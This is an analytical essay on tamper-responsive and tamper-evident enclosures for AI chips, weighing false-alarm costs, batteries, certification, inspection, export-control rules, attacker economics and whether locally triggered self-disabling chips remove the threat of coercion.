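A barrier around a single chip gives an attacker less surface to attack and less to gain than one around a rack. The rack has about 900 times the surface of the chip, and one undetected hole could expose 72 GPUs. An attacker would probably need something like a focused ion beam to alter the circuits behind a chip-sized barrier. The manufacturer could also fit such a barrier before anyone had a chance to divert the chip. Petrie and Aarne would still consider adding a larger enclosure around the chip-sized barrier, to make those tools harder to position.

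Large enclosures are quicker to develop because they depend less on the details of a particular chip. The NVL72 uses an open rack standard, so one design might fit several products. But technicians need to get inside data-centre hardware, and an enclosure is safest if nobody ever opens it.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Dubey et al., 2024) reports that Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training on about 16,000 H100s, and attributes 58.7% of them to GPU problems. That is about 246 problems, or roughly 10 a year for every 100 GPUs. Many may have needed only a restart. If one in ten required a new GPU, a sealed rack of 72 would lose an average of between three and four GPUs in five years, and eight spares would be enough for about 99% of racks, provided the failures were independent. If half the problems required a new GPU, the average rack would lose 18 over the same period.

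Eight spares would also add 11% to the number of GPUs. As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne would accept extra costs of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulations required the hardware and 20% if it had high-level support. Spares only help if the rest of the system can work around a dead chip. This is simpler in an NVL72, which connects its GPUs through central switches, than in Google's grids of AI chips, where a failed chip disrupts the routes between others. Spare GPUs don't help if a pump or power supply fails.

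Enclosing each tray looks like the best compromise for a first retrofit. Technicians could remove a faulty tray without disturbing the others, and a false alarm would disable four chips.

The building itself could serve as the barrier. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that operators could already use proven technologies to build facilities that protect AI models from advanced state attackers. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* proposes adding tamper-evident cameras and access controls that outsiders could check. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses*, a three-week study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, estimates that the parts for guarded sites with cheap enclosures, sensors and surprise inspections would cost under 1% of what the cluster costs. These schemes avoid most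 of the heat and repair problems because people can go in and fix things. But they don't make a chip disable itself, so they no longer constrain an owner who expels the inspectors.

### What false alarms would cost

If an operator had 100,000 chips, each in its own enclosure, and each enclosure had one false alarm per 1,000 years, the operator would lose about 100 chips a year to false alarms. The chip count and the alarm rate are assumptions chosen to make the arithmetic easy.

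With 72 chips in each enclosure, there would be about 1,389 enclosures. At the same rate per enclosure, they would have about 1.4 false alarms a year, each destroying 72 chips, so the average loss would again be 100. In general, with *N* chips, *m* chips per enclosure and *r* false alarms per enclosure per year:

chips lost per year = (*N* / *m*) × *r* × *m* = *N* × *r*

The size of the enclosure doesn't change the average number of chips lost per year, but it changes how much the losses vary. The operator with single-chip enclosures would lose between 80 and 120 chips in most years, while the one with sealed racks would lose none in about a quarter of years and at least 216 in about one year in six. A small company with two sealed racks could lose half its computing power at once.

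Losing 100 chips a year to false alarms is a small loss compared with ordinary failures. At Meta's rate, 100,000 GPUs would have around 10,000 problems a year. If a tenth of those required a replacement, false alarms would raise annual replacements from 1,000 to 1,100. The operator would notice the extra cost but could afford it.

However, the result depends heavily on two assumptions. One is that a rack's enclosure has no more false alarms than a chip's. A rack's mesh is larger, so it has more places to crack and more connections that can work loose. If an enclosed board has one false alarm per 1,000 years and the rate grows in proportion to surface area, the same fleet in sealed racks, each with 180 times the surface, would have 250 false alarms a year and lose 18,000 chips. The true figure would probably be much lower, because some false alarms come from the sensor electronics and not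 the mesh, but a developer would need to measure the rate before sealing whole racks.

The other assumption is that false alarms happen independently. A cooling failure can overheat a whole hall at once. If one such failure every ten years triggered all 10,000 chips in a hall, it would add an average of 1,000 lost chips a year, ten times the number lost to independent false alarms. This is a good reason to pause at moderate heat, as IBM does, and to set the ordinary thermal shutdown well below the temperature that triggers the tamper response. A faulty batch of sensors could do similar damage, and no temperature threshold would prevent that.

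### Batteries, shipping and storage

An enclosure that monitors itself while unplugged needs a battery, which must eventually be replaced. If each battery lasted five years, an operator with 100,000 separate enclosures would replace 20,000 a year, or about 55 a day. Sealing whole racks instead would reduce this to fewer than 300 a year. Petrie and Aarne allow for a battery inside or outside the enclosure. An external battery is more practical because a technician can replace it while the main power keeps the sensors running. If the technician first unplugs the chip, or the main power fails during the replacement, the loss of power may trigger the tamper response.

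A chip in a warehouse has to run its tamper sensors on battery power alone. If the battery lasts a year and a customs dispute lasts 14 months, the owner may receive disabled chips. The manufacturer could wait to activate the tamper response until the chips reach the data centre, but then a smuggler could divert and alter them on the way. IBM avoided that risk by shipping its cards with the keys already installed. Someone would have to recharge or replace the batteries of chips in long storage, and guard the chips during the work.

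Retrofitted enclosures leave a similar gap, because the chip travels unprotected until someone fits the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne say this may require extra security in the supply chain.

### What developers have shown

Private Machines has come closest to enclosing a full computer. NIST's *Certificate #3932* gave the company's ENFORCER R1 an overall FIPS 140-2 level 4 rating in May 2021. According to the company's *FIPS 140-2 Security Policy*, the device can hold a complete server motherboard, with up to four memory sticks and several drives, in a metal box wrapped in a tamper-sensitive membrane. A security chip constantly sends a random signal across the membrane and checks what comes back. If the membrane breaks, the chip erases the secrets, and the company won't reinitialise the device afterwards.

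The certificate excludes the motherboard from its requirements and is valid only while the motherboard stays off. Switching it on permanently invalidates the certificate and erases most of the secrets. HashiCorp's partner listing *Private Machines* promotes a related product, the ENFORCER SRX1, as the first "cloud-ready server" certified to level 4. If that claim rests on the R1's certificate, the laboratory certified the protection around a server that had to stay off. The approved parts include no GPU, and processors on boards of this type use at most about 100 watts.

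The newer ENFORCER R2 may narrow this gap. CybersecTools says it runs standard operating systems and applications inside its protected boundary. If so, a tamper-responsive enclosure can house a working general-purpose computer. However, the description does not mention a GPU, and the company has not yet shown that the approach can handle ten times the heat.

A startup called TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware that use sensor layers and conductive traces to detect intrusion. It has not publicly demonstrated one on a GPU under full load. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) cites TamperSec's work, but the paper's own method avoids the need for such enclosures by recording fingerprints of the data that leaves a data centre.

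Researchers connected to FlexHEG have demonstrated separate pieces. One prototype measures a chip's power use in fine detail, which could help a guarantee processor check what the chip is doing but doesn't keep intruders out. *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (BSides Las Vegas, 2025) describes tests, partly funded by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, that physically destroyed an older NVIDIA GPU, the P100. The project deferred combining the destruction mechanism with tamper sensors and making the result safe to handle.

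Shielded racks are already available to stop radio emissions from leaking secrets, and *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) calls for them around systems that hold valuable AI models. A rack of AI hardware can therefore work inside a metal enclosure. However, a shielded rack doesn't need to detect drilling, and technicians can open its door.

An essay from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes a three-year programme, costing about $30 million, to build a prototype that combines an enclosure with a guarantee processor and works in realistic conditions. Industry would then have to develop it into a product. The sum is small for the chip industry, but the essay argues that companies are unlikely to build the technology on their own because no single company has the right mix of skills and incentives.

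### How long deployment would take

Petrie and Aarne's April 2025 estimates for redesigning the leading chips with built-in FlexHEG hardware and displacing older chips add up to 3.7 to 7.9 years. The redesign time is a rough guess. The displacement time comes from data on NVIDIA chips by Epoch AI, a research institute, and assumes that the world's stock of AI computing power keeps growing at the same rate.

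Growth in computing power matters because new chips mostly reduce old ones to a small share of the total before anyone throws the old ones away. If every new chip has the enclosure, and old chips stop mattering once they make up a tenth of all computing power, this takes 2.8 years when the total grows 2.3-fold a year and 5.7 years when it grows 1.5-fold. It would take longer if one large manufacturer kept selling chips without the enclosure.

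Development time counts from when manufacturers begin serious work, which none has publicly committed to. Petrie and Aarne wanted FlexHEG ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. Built-in hardware will almost certainly miss the 2027 target. A retrofit might still be ready for some of those data centres, but Petrie and Aarne's estimate of two to four years for a retrofit also assumes a major development effort.

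Certification could add to the wait, because new enclosures have to queue for review. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* (2025) lists the ENFORCER R2 as awaiting review in September 2025. NVIDIA now releases a new generation of data-centre GPUs about once a year. If each generation needed a newly certified enclosure, and certification took a year or more, customers would have to buy chips a generation old or install new ones before their enclosures were certified. An enclosure built to the dimensions of a standard tray might avoid this, if the certifiers agreed that changing the GPUs inside did not require a new test.

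## Against whom would tamper response work, and when is a broken seal enough?

A tamper-responsive enclosure makes repairs harder and will occasionally destroy a chip that nobody has attacked. A tamper-evident enclosure, which only leaves traces of an intrusion, avoids most of these problems. It needs no self-destruct mechanism and probably no battery, and a false alarm leads to an inspector's visit rather than the loss of a chip. Whether tamper evidence is enough depends mainly on whether the person opening the chip minds getting caught.

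### Covert and overt adversaries

A covert adversary cheats only if it expects to get away with it, while an overt adversary breaks the rules openly. Petrie and Aarne treat AI companies under domestic regulation as covert. They expect such a company to involve only a few trusted employees in any cheating, because anyone who knew might become a whistleblower. But they also mention Volkswagen, where dozens of employees worked on the changes that let cars wrongly pass emissions tests.

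A government can be a covert or an open adversary. It might hide its cheating while it belongs to a treaty, then leave the treaty and continue openly.

For a covert adversary, cheating is worthwhile only if:

gain from cheating > chance of discovery × loss if discovered

Suppose a government would gain $1 billion from secretly breaking a limit on AI training, and the sanctions would cost it $5 billion. Any chance of discovery above 20% should deter it, and a seal helps by raising that chance. But if the gain were $6 billion, the government would come out ahead even if discovery were certain, so no seal could deter it. The only remaining option is to reduce the gain by making the chips stop working before anyone can remove their controls.

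Real governments don't calculate this neatly, but the inequality shows that a seal works only if inspectors can visit, other countries are willing to impose a penalty, and the harm is slow enough for the penalty to matter. If a forbidden training run takes two months and inspectors come every six months, the owner may have the finished model before anyone sees the broken seal.

### What inspectors can catch

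Inspectors don't have to check every chip. If they check a random fraction *p* of the chips, and the owner has tampered with *k* of them, the chance of finding at least one is about:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If inspectors check 1% of the chips in a large data centre, they have a 1% chance of catching an owner who has opened one chip, a 63% chance if the owner has opened 100, and more than a 99% chance if the owner has opened 500. In *Part III* of the FlexHEG report, Aarne and Petrie (2025) apply the same reasoning to factory tests and calculate that testing one device in 1,000 would give a 63% chance of catching a batch of 1,000 compromised devices.

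This assumes that the inspectors can find the chips. An owner could report a few opened chips as lost, or divert a large number to a secret data centre, where nobody would check the seals. Aarne and Petrie therefore want an international registry of relevant chips and data centres, with intelligence agencies looking for unregistered sites. A missing chip should count against its owner much as a broken seal would.

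It also assumes that a careful intruder can't open and reclose a seal without leaving a mark. Some Cold War seals could reportedly be defeated this way. Petrie and Aarne still think it would be hard to defeat seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing, especially if cameras record the building day and night.

They recommend developing a tamper-evident enclosure first. They estimate that adapting existing methods would take 2 to 10 person-years of work and that the enclosure could be deployed in one to three years. A tamper-responsive enclosure that could withstand a government acting openly might need a separate project, perhaps run by governments with access to classified research.

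### Four uses for a protected chip

The same enclosure can serve several purposes, and each one involves a different kind of attacker:

| Purpose | Likely attacker | Is a broken seal enough? | What the chip should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check past compliance with a treaty | A state that fears discovery | Usually, if inspectors can visit | Erasing its signing key helps but isn't essential |
| Bind future use | An owner who may break the rules openly | No | Disable itself |
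| Protect model weights | A thief or a rogue employee | No | Erase its data and keys |
| Deny working chips to someone who seizes or smuggles them | Someone who wants to use them | No | Disable itself, and also detect misuse when nobody has opened it |

Two countries might agree to limit AI training and use attestations from their chips to show that they had complied. A country that no longer cared about appearing to comply could stop providing attestations, so the system only has to detect cheating by a country that still wants to appear compliant.

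A seal doesn't stop that country from extracting a chip's signing key and forging claims with it. But once an inspector finds the broken seal, the other side can disregard everything the chip has signed since the last inspection, so more frequent inspections leave less of the record in doubt. If the chip also erased its key when someone opened it, the country couldn't extract the key to forge claims in the first place.

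This works only if the state fears discovery enough. Petrie and Aarne expect a state to assign hundreds of specialists to a covert operation, and they suggest the Biological Weapons Convention as a precedent for imperfect checks that still gave states a reason not to cheat. The precedent is awkward because the Soviet Union ran a huge secret biological weapons programme for years after joining. A determined state may cheat even when discovery would be very embarrassing.

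Binding future use is harder. Suppose a country promises never to train a model above a certain size on its chips, and five years later a new government renounces the promise and expels the inspectors. If the chips have only seals, technicians can start removing the controls the next morning, and the world will learn nothing new from the broken seals. If the chips destroy themselves when opened, instead of just erasing their keys, the government can either keep using them under the old limit or try to defeat the enclosures. The limit then holds as long as defeating the enclosures costs more than exceeding the limit is worth.

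Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model. A broken seal might help the owner find the thief, but it can't make the weights secret again. The chip therefore needs to erase its data and keys as soon as it detects tampering, but it can leave its circuits intact.

An enclosure protects weights only against physical theft. A hacker who gets into the servers, or an employee with permission to download the model, can take the weights without touching a chip.

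### A smuggler who never opens the casing

The last use is the one that interests export-control officials most, and a tamper sensor does surprisingly little for it on its own.

Suppose a company in Malaysia legally buys 1,000 protected chips. It puts them back in their original packaging and sells them to a buyer in China, who installs them in a data centre. Nobody cuts a mesh or overheats a chip. The firmware still has its genuine signature, and the batteries have plenty of charge left. The sensors detect nothing to distinguish this from an ordinary delivery, so the chips start up and work normally.

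*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence from 2023 that smugglers had diverted AI chips to restricted countries on a large scale, and a smuggler has no reason to open a chip that already works.

A location check or an operating licence gives the smuggler a reason to tamper with the chip. If the chip slows down when it can't prove where it is, the buyer in China has to remove the check to get full performance, which may mean opening the enclosure. The tamper response then protects the check or licence, but these may bring back the outside control that a purely local trigger was supposed to avoid. A check that only reported the chip's location would avoid this, but the smuggled chip would keep running.

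Seizure raises a similar problem. If soldiers take over a data centre and leave the racks running, the sensors have nothing to detect. If they unplug the racks and load them onto trucks, the tamper circuits switch to battery power. A chip that treats a dead battery as an attack will eventually disable itself, but a one-year battery gives the soldiers a year to plug it in somewhere else.

The data centre's staff could instead have a switch that sets off the tamper response before they leave. This would work without a network connection, but somebody would have to reach the switch in time, and a phone call to that person would be enough to destroy the chips. Alternatively, the chip could require a secret from its owner each time it powers on. Unplugged chips would then be useless to the soldiers unless they could force the owner to hand it over.

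### The American rule on seizure and tampering

The United States briefly tried to make data centres deal with both problems. In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls, issued the AI diffusion rule. It would have required a licence to export advanced AI chips almost anywhere, with exceptions for 18 close partners and for small orders.

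Data-centre operators could avoid applying for a licence for every shipment by becoming "validated end users". *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes two versions of this status. Companies based in the United States or a partner country could qualify to build data centres in most of the world. Companies based in most other countries, such as India or Brazil, could qualify to buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 advanced GPUs through 2027. Companies from China and other countries under an American arms embargo could not apply.

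In return, an operator had to have procedures "to address and prevent seizure of chips" and install "software and hardware mechanisms to detect and defeat tampering, such as illicit modification". It had to work with the supplier on measures against theft and tampering in transit, inspect the chips on arrival, and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. It also had to account for its chips twice a year and keep them in windowless server rooms.

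The rule didn't require chips to disable themselves or specify how strong an attack the mechanisms had to defeat, so an operator might have argued that secure boot, cameras and guards were enough. The word "defeat" suggests more than a seal, because a seal only records tampering. The wording on seizure was just as open to interpretation, and could have meant anything from armed guards to a plan for erasing keys.

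No operator ever had to test these interpretations. Most of the rule's requirements were due to apply from 15 May 2025, but Hogan Lovells (2025), another law firm, noted that the clauses on seizure and tampering at data centres would not take effect until 15 January 2026. On 13 May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and would not enforce it in the meantime. When the January date passed, the rule was still in the regulations, but nobody was enforcing it.

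The rescission became formal on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) withdrew the regulations that implemented the diffusion rule and confirmed that the government had never enforced it. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), only a few parts of the rule survive, including an exception for companies that develop and manufacture chips. Gayed's investor newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)* (2026), lists the validated end-user scheme for data centres among the deleted parts. The clauses on seizure and tampering applied only to members of that scheme, so they no longer bind anyone.

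The replacement relies more on knowing who the customers are. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau considers the risk of diversion higher than normal. Chips going to companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter files reports.

The new rule also covers people who use a chip without possessing it. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), from the law firm Wiley, the bureau had taken the view since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export. A Chinese company could therefore legally use a foreign data centre to rent chips it could not legally buy. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will supply such companies with more than a set amount of computing power, equivalent to about 760 advanced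 chips by the White House's 2025 conversion. No enclosure could enforce this limit, because customers can use rented chips over the internet without going near them.

### A state that owns the chips

Unlike a burglar, an owner can take the chips to a laboratory, work on them for months, and sacrifice some of them in the process. If the owner is a state that has openly abandoned its commitments, it can also put thousands of experts on the problem without hiding the work. O'Gara and colleagues conclude that protection against tampering may have to withstand attackers up to and including states.

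Judging by the public literature, Petrie and Aarne consider today's best secure enclosures very difficult to get around, but they think states can probably defeat them. They say the cost of defeating each additional device is hard to estimate.

The public record doesn't settle whom tamper response would stop. In 2001 researchers at the University of Cambridge extracted a secret key from an IBM 4758, despite its level 4 certificate, but this doesn't show that anyone can get through the device's mesh undetected. As of April 2025, nobody had publicly broken any of the four level 4 devices then on sale. This is mildly encouraging, but an intelligence agency that had broken one would keep quiet. These devices are also rare, so academic researchers may not have tried very hard.

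AI chips might start out less resistant to tampering than IBM's modules. Aarne and Petrie warn that commercial chip designers usually plan for less capable attackers than a treaty would require, and that pressure to release products quickly reduces security testing. Customers can't easily judge how secure the chips are. An open project with expert review might produce a more secure design, but it would take longer.

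Rival blocs could also use their distrust to improve the hardware. Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc could build the enclosures for the other's chips, which would give it a good reason to make them as strong as possible. Alternatively, each bloc could supply one of two nested enclosures, so that an attacker had to get through both. Either arrangement would need a defence against flaws or triggers that a maker had planted. Two enclosures would also cost more and make cooling harder.

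### One chip or ten thousand

"Can a state break it?" is too crude a question, because some attackers need only one chip and others need thousands.

To steal a model, an attacker may need to compromise only one chip, and can practise on others of the same type before trying one that holds the weights. A failed attempt erases that chip's secrets, but if the company runs the same model on thousands of chips, the attacker can try another. A large model may not fit on one chip. At one byte per parameter, Meta's largest Llama 3 model, with 405 billion parameters, would need at least six 80-gigabyte H100s. Even then, the attacker would need to compromise only a handful of chips, or perhaps just one whose keys can decrypt what the others send it.

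An owner trying to escape a limit on training would have to compromise far more chips. Training a leading model takes thousands of chips, and Petrie and Aarne say that getting around a licensing system could mean modifying thousands or even millions. Rules about how people may run or adjust a finished model fall in between, according to Aarne and Petrie. A few compromised chips would be enough to break these rules on a small scale, but doing so on a larger scale would take more.

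A simple formula shows why this matters. Suppose an attacker spends *F* on research to find a method that works. Each attempt on a chip then costs *a* and succeeds with probability *s*, and each failure ruins a chip worth *v*. To get *n* usable chips, the attacker needs about *n*/*s* attempts and ruins *n*(1 − *s*)/*s* chips along the way. The total cost is:

*F* + *n* × [*a* + (1 − *s*)*v*] / *s*

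The table compares two methods that each cost $200 million to discover, for chips worth $30,000. All the figures are invented for illustration.

| | Slow, unreliable method | Quick, reliable method |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of each attempt | $20,000 | $500 |
| Success rate | 50% | 98% |
| Cost per usable chip, after research | $70,000 | about $1,100 |
| Total for 1 chip | about $200 million | about $200 million |
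| Total for 10,000 chips | $900 million | about $211 million |
| Total for 1 million chips | about $70 billion | about $1.3 billion |

Stealing a model costs about $200 million even if each chip is made slower to open, so the designer has to make the first success harder. A leading model may well be worth more than $200 million to a rival government. If so, an enclosure at this level would protect the weights from criminals and most companies but not from that government.

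For an owner who wants a million chips, the slow method adds more than twice the original purchase price to the cost of each usable chip. It is also slow enough for the chips to lose ground to newer ones. If each attempt took a day, an owner with 50 workstations would need 400 days to unlock 10,000 chips.

This suggests that designers should focus on making a successful attack hard to repeat. Besides giving each chip its own secrets, they could vary the mesh layout between chips, so that a map of one chip's mesh would be of little use on another.

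Tamper response helps only against physical attacks. If an attacker finds a bug in the firmware that enforces the limit, the same short piece of code may unlock every chip without anyone opening an enclosure, which would reduce the cost per chip to almost zero. The manufacturer could fix the bug with an update, but an owner who has openly abandoned the rules will not install it. Making updates compulsory would bring back the remote command channel that this design is meant to avoid.

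Petrie and Aarne think the protection can be imperfect as long as it makes breaking the rules not worthwhile for most actors in most circumstances. Whether it does also depends on the attacker's other options. A government that could buy unprotected chips on the black market for $60,000 each would have no reason to spend $70,000 unlocking a protected one. Once unlocking a chip costs more than buying an unprotected one, a stronger enclosure would add little, and the effort would be better spent on finding the unprotected chips.

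## Does a purely local trigger remove the threat of coercion?

Someone selling self-disabling chips to a government that fears being switched off from abroad could offer it a short argument:

1. To coerce an owner by threatening a shutdown, somebody must be able to choose when the chips stop and whose chips stop.
2. A tamper trigger gives no outsider that choice, because only a physical attack on the chip sets it off.
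3. The owner can avoid the shutdown by leaving the chip intact.
4. Therefore a tamper trigger gives outsiders no means of coercion.

The first premise follows from what a threat is. "Do this or I'll stop your chips" also implies "if you do it, I won't", so whoever makes the threat must be able both to stop the chips and to leave them running. The third premise is needed because someone can have power over an owner even when nobody controls the shutdown. If every chip destroyed itself on a fixed date, nobody could choose when, but whoever sold the replacements could set the price.

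If the premises hold, a purely local trigger removes the threats of blackmail and of a mass shutdown in wartime. It also removes the risk of a stolen signing key, since there is no key to steal. Ansari describes the main objection to remote disablement as political, because it creates "a single point of geopolitical leverage", which this chip would not have. Manufacturers may still lose sales, because customers who can't check the design may buy elsewhere. The exporting government could also still refuse to sell any more chips.

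According to *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, hardware enforcement still consists largely of policy proposals rather than designs engineers could build. The premises can therefore be tested only against plans, which differ in important ways.

### Who can change the trigger

Suppose a chip normally runs at 75 °C and its tamper circuit treats any temperature above 110 °C as an attack. If that limit is stored in updatable firmware, whoever signs the firmware can lower it to 60 °C, and every chip that installs the update will destroy itself as soon as it warms up. The trigger is still local, but the signer has decided when it goes off. The signer could also limit the update to chips with certain serial numbers, or add a new trigger, such as a date.

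An owner can refuse the update, but only if they notice the problem. An update that fixes a real bug and also changes one number would be easy to accept.

The best reply is to put the tamper circuit where no update can reach it. The separate circuit that Petrie and colleagues propose nearly achieves this, but it could still have updatable firmware of its own. The limits that trigger the circuit also have to be fixed, in the wiring or in read-only memory. A manufacturer could then never correct a badly set limit, so owners would have to put up with the false alarms until they replaced the chips.

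As a compromise, the hardware could allow signers to change a tamper circuit's settings only within a fixed range. Petrie and Aarne suggest a similar range, within which changing a value could need fewer signatures than changing the whole system. If the hardware accepted temperature limits only between 100 °C and 120 °C, a hostile signer could lower the limit only to 100 °C, which a chip running at 75 °C would not reach. A thief with the signing keys could raise it to 120 °C, so the designer would have to make sure the chip's defences still worked at that temperature.

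### Updates that an owner can't skip

Fixing the tamper circuit settles who can destroy the chip, but a FlexHEG device's guarantee processor can also stop the device from running. Dalrymple, who originated the proposal, wanted the processor to have this power. In *flexHEG*, a February 2025 talk, he said that the owner should be able to trust the hardware not to leak or alter data, while the governing authority should control which computations it will run. He ruled out any "secret lever" for shutting down an owner's work, but this still allows a publicly known lever, which is enough for blackmail.

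Compulsory updates could be used for coercion. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a basic scheme in which a few major states or blocs act as "approvers" and must all sign each update. Every update has an expiry date, perhaps a month away for the first versions and three months for later ones. If the chip's clock reaches that date before the owner installs a new update, the chip locks. Aarne and Petrie acknowledge that approvers could use the deadline to extract excessive concessions.

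This threat is less targeted than refusing one country's licences. When the same update covers every chip, a state that blocks it locks its own chips too. That should discourage most states, but a country with 2% of the world's chips would risk little by threatening the other 98%. A state that had secretly learned to bypass the controls on its own chips would risk nothing, and Aarne and Petrie consider this case particularly dangerous. If a majority of states could approve updates, they could also pass rules that single out a country, for example by slowing down a type of chip that only that country used much.

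Shorter deadlines would make the threat more urgent. Dalrymple wanted new policies to reach chips as often as every ten minutes, so that an authority could respond to an AI emergency. If a chip kept working under its old policy when a new one failed to arrive, an owner could evade an emergency order by unplugging the receiver. If the chip stopped instead, the owner would have minutes rather than months to settle a dispute.

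#### Approval by several states

As with shared licensing, each extra signature makes an abusive rule harder to impose but a needed update easier to block. Aarne and Petrie's remedy is to treat these as separate decisions. All the approvers would have to sign a new rule, but fewer could extend the life of the existing ones. With three approvers, the choice looks like this:

| Signatures needed to extend the old rules | Refusals needed to lock the chips | Main weakness |
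|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | One approver can secretly keep using the old rules |
| 2 | 2 | Two approvers can make demands of the third |
| 3 | 1 | Any approver can hold the others hostage |

Requiring only one signature protects best against coercion, because an approver can always keep its own chips running. But it also lets a state publicly agree to a stricter rule, privately extend the old one, and keep following the old one in some of its data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each approver's signing key inside a device that numbers its signatures and will not issue two that conflict, but they leave the details to future research.

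A country that isn't an approver would need a friendly state among the approvers. Aarne and Petrie propose that smaller states could share a seat, but this would help only if those states agreed with each other.

#### A minimum that nobody can take away

The other main reply is a baseline ruleset, a permanent set of permissions that the chip falls back on when its current rules expire. It might allow any computation on a small enough cluster, along with specific jobs that the authorities had already signed as safe, such as running a particular AI model. If a company used 10,000 chips both to serve approved models to customers and to train new ones, it could keep serving customers after its rules expired but would have to stop the large training runs. Threatening to withhold an update would still put pressure on the company, but much less than threatening to shut down everything.

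Aarne and Petrie compare the baseline to a bill of rights. Deciding how much it should allow is difficult. They point out that a generous baseline would leave little for the other rules to control, while a strict one would be almost the same as having none. Nobody could force owners to fix a flaw in the baseline, so an owner who found a way around its limits could keep using that workaround for the life of the chip. Aarne and Petrie expect a baseline to be very hard to build into early versions, and they doubt that a major state would accept being shut out of advanced AI research indefinitely.

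Dalrymple had hoped for a stronger safeguard, in which an update could permanently rule out certain kinds of future policy. Two months later, the report he wrote with Petrie and others concluded that this was most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. Someone would have to define "kill switch" precisely enough for a chip to recognise one, then write permanent firmware that enforced the definition without mistakes. Even if that were possible, the people in charge of the rules might not want to limit their own power.

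Making updates voluntary would be much simpler. Owners would then install only the updates that benefited them, so the rules could loosen over time but never tighten. Aarne and Petrie call this a ratchet. Voluntary updates would remove nearly all the leverage, but they would also prevent anyone from responding to a new danger or forcing owners to install a security fix.

In their 2024 report, Petrie and colleagues suggested a compromise in which up-to-date chips could refuse to work with outdated ones or to send them the newest AI models. An outdated chip would keep calculating, but whoever signed the updates could still withhold them as leverage.

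### What the tamper circuit protects

A tamper circuit responds the same way whatever is inside the enclosure. If the enclosure contains a licence check, the circuit stops the owner from removing the check, so the local trigger strengthens the remote control that the buyer feared.

This is a change from today's chips. Ansari cites a RAND finding that the H100's security features don't protect the GPU's operation from physical attack, so a determined owner might be able to remove a licence check added to that chip. Some proposals aim to prevent this. *The Closing Window* (2026) suggests that governments require new AI chips to have tamper-resistant location tracking and to work only if they can prove where they are.

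A rough calculation shows how much difference the enclosure makes. An owner under threat won't concede more than the cheapest way out would cost, so the most that an authority can extract per chip is:

min(*L*, *B*)

Here *L* is what the owner would lose if the chip stopped working, and *B* is the cost of bypassing the control. If the chip is worth $30,000 to its owner and bypassing the licence check costs $5,000, the threat is worth at most $5,000. If a tamper-responsive enclosure raises the cost of bypassing it to $70,000, that maximum rises to $30,000. For an owner with 100,000 chips, the maximum rises from $500 million to $3 billion. These figures are invented, but the enclosure increases the authority's leverage whenever bypassing the control would otherwise cost less than losing the chip.

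The second premise still holds, because the coercion here comes from the licence, not the tamper trigger. But the buyer depends on the whole chip, so a safe trigger does little to protect them if it enforces a licence that can be used to coerce them.

The safest design is one limited to attestation. Petrie and colleagues argue that FlexHEG devices that only verified claims would not give states any coercive power they didn't already have. The owner could refuse to make a claim. Other countries might respond with sanctions, but the chips would keep running.

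The owner still needs other people and other chips to accept its attestations. In Petrie and Aarne's protocol for linking chips into a cluster, each guarantee processor looks up the public keys of the chips it will send data to, typically in a table that the manufacturer supplies. The manufacturer could stop a country's new chips from joining a cluster by leaving them out of the table. In another version of the protocol, the guarantee processor asks an outside system for permission to connect, which can be time-limited. The outside system could then break up a cluster by letting its permission expire, without stopping any chip. A cautious buyer would insist on a local table that it can edit.

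### Repairs, batteries and unlocking

According to the third premise, an owner can avoid a shutdown by leaving the chip intact. But if the chip treats a dead battery as an attack, it can shut down even when left intact. If only the manufacturer can replace the battery, it can choose which countries to serve and when to stop serving them, the kind of choice described in the first premise.

With five-year batteries, a refusal would put about a fifth of an owner's chips at risk in the first year and all of them within five. Because the effect is slow, it would give little leverage in a sudden war but a fair amount in a long trade dispute.

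Relying on the manufacturer for replacement batteries is one of the easier problems to fix. If the enclosure used a standard external battery, the owner could buy replacements from other suppliers and keep spares. Buyers of ordinary chips already depend on the manufacturer for parts and firmware fixes, so only dependence beyond that counts against a self-disabling chip.

If chips can be unlocked after a false alarm, their owner still depends on whoever holds the key. Permanently destroying the chips is less coercive in this respect, because nobody can demand a concession for reviving them, but the owner will need replacements. At one false alarm per 1,000 chips a year, spares equal to only about 0.5% of the total would cover five years.

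### Triggers that a saboteur provokes

Tamper sensors sometimes react to harmless faults, so a saboteur might create conditions that look like an attack. This would let an outsider choose whose chips stopped and when, contrary to the second premise.

A saboteur standing next to the chips could smash them, so the tamper response adds little to that danger. It adds more if a disturbance would permanently destroy a protected chip but not an ordinary one, especially if the disturbance affects a whole hall of chips. The saboteur could also pass the damage off as an accident, which is useful for secret sabotage but less so for blackmail, because the victim has to know who is making the threat.

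A saboteur who can act remotely is a more serious threat than one who must be on site. A tamper circuit may have no wire from the processor, but it is still exposed to the processor's heat and may share its power supply. Firmware controls how hard the chip works, and other software controls the building's cooling. If malicious code could push the temperature or supply voltage past a tamper limit, an attacker abroad could destroy the chips. The device would then have a remote command channel in effect, even though its circuit diagram showed the tamper circuit as isolated.

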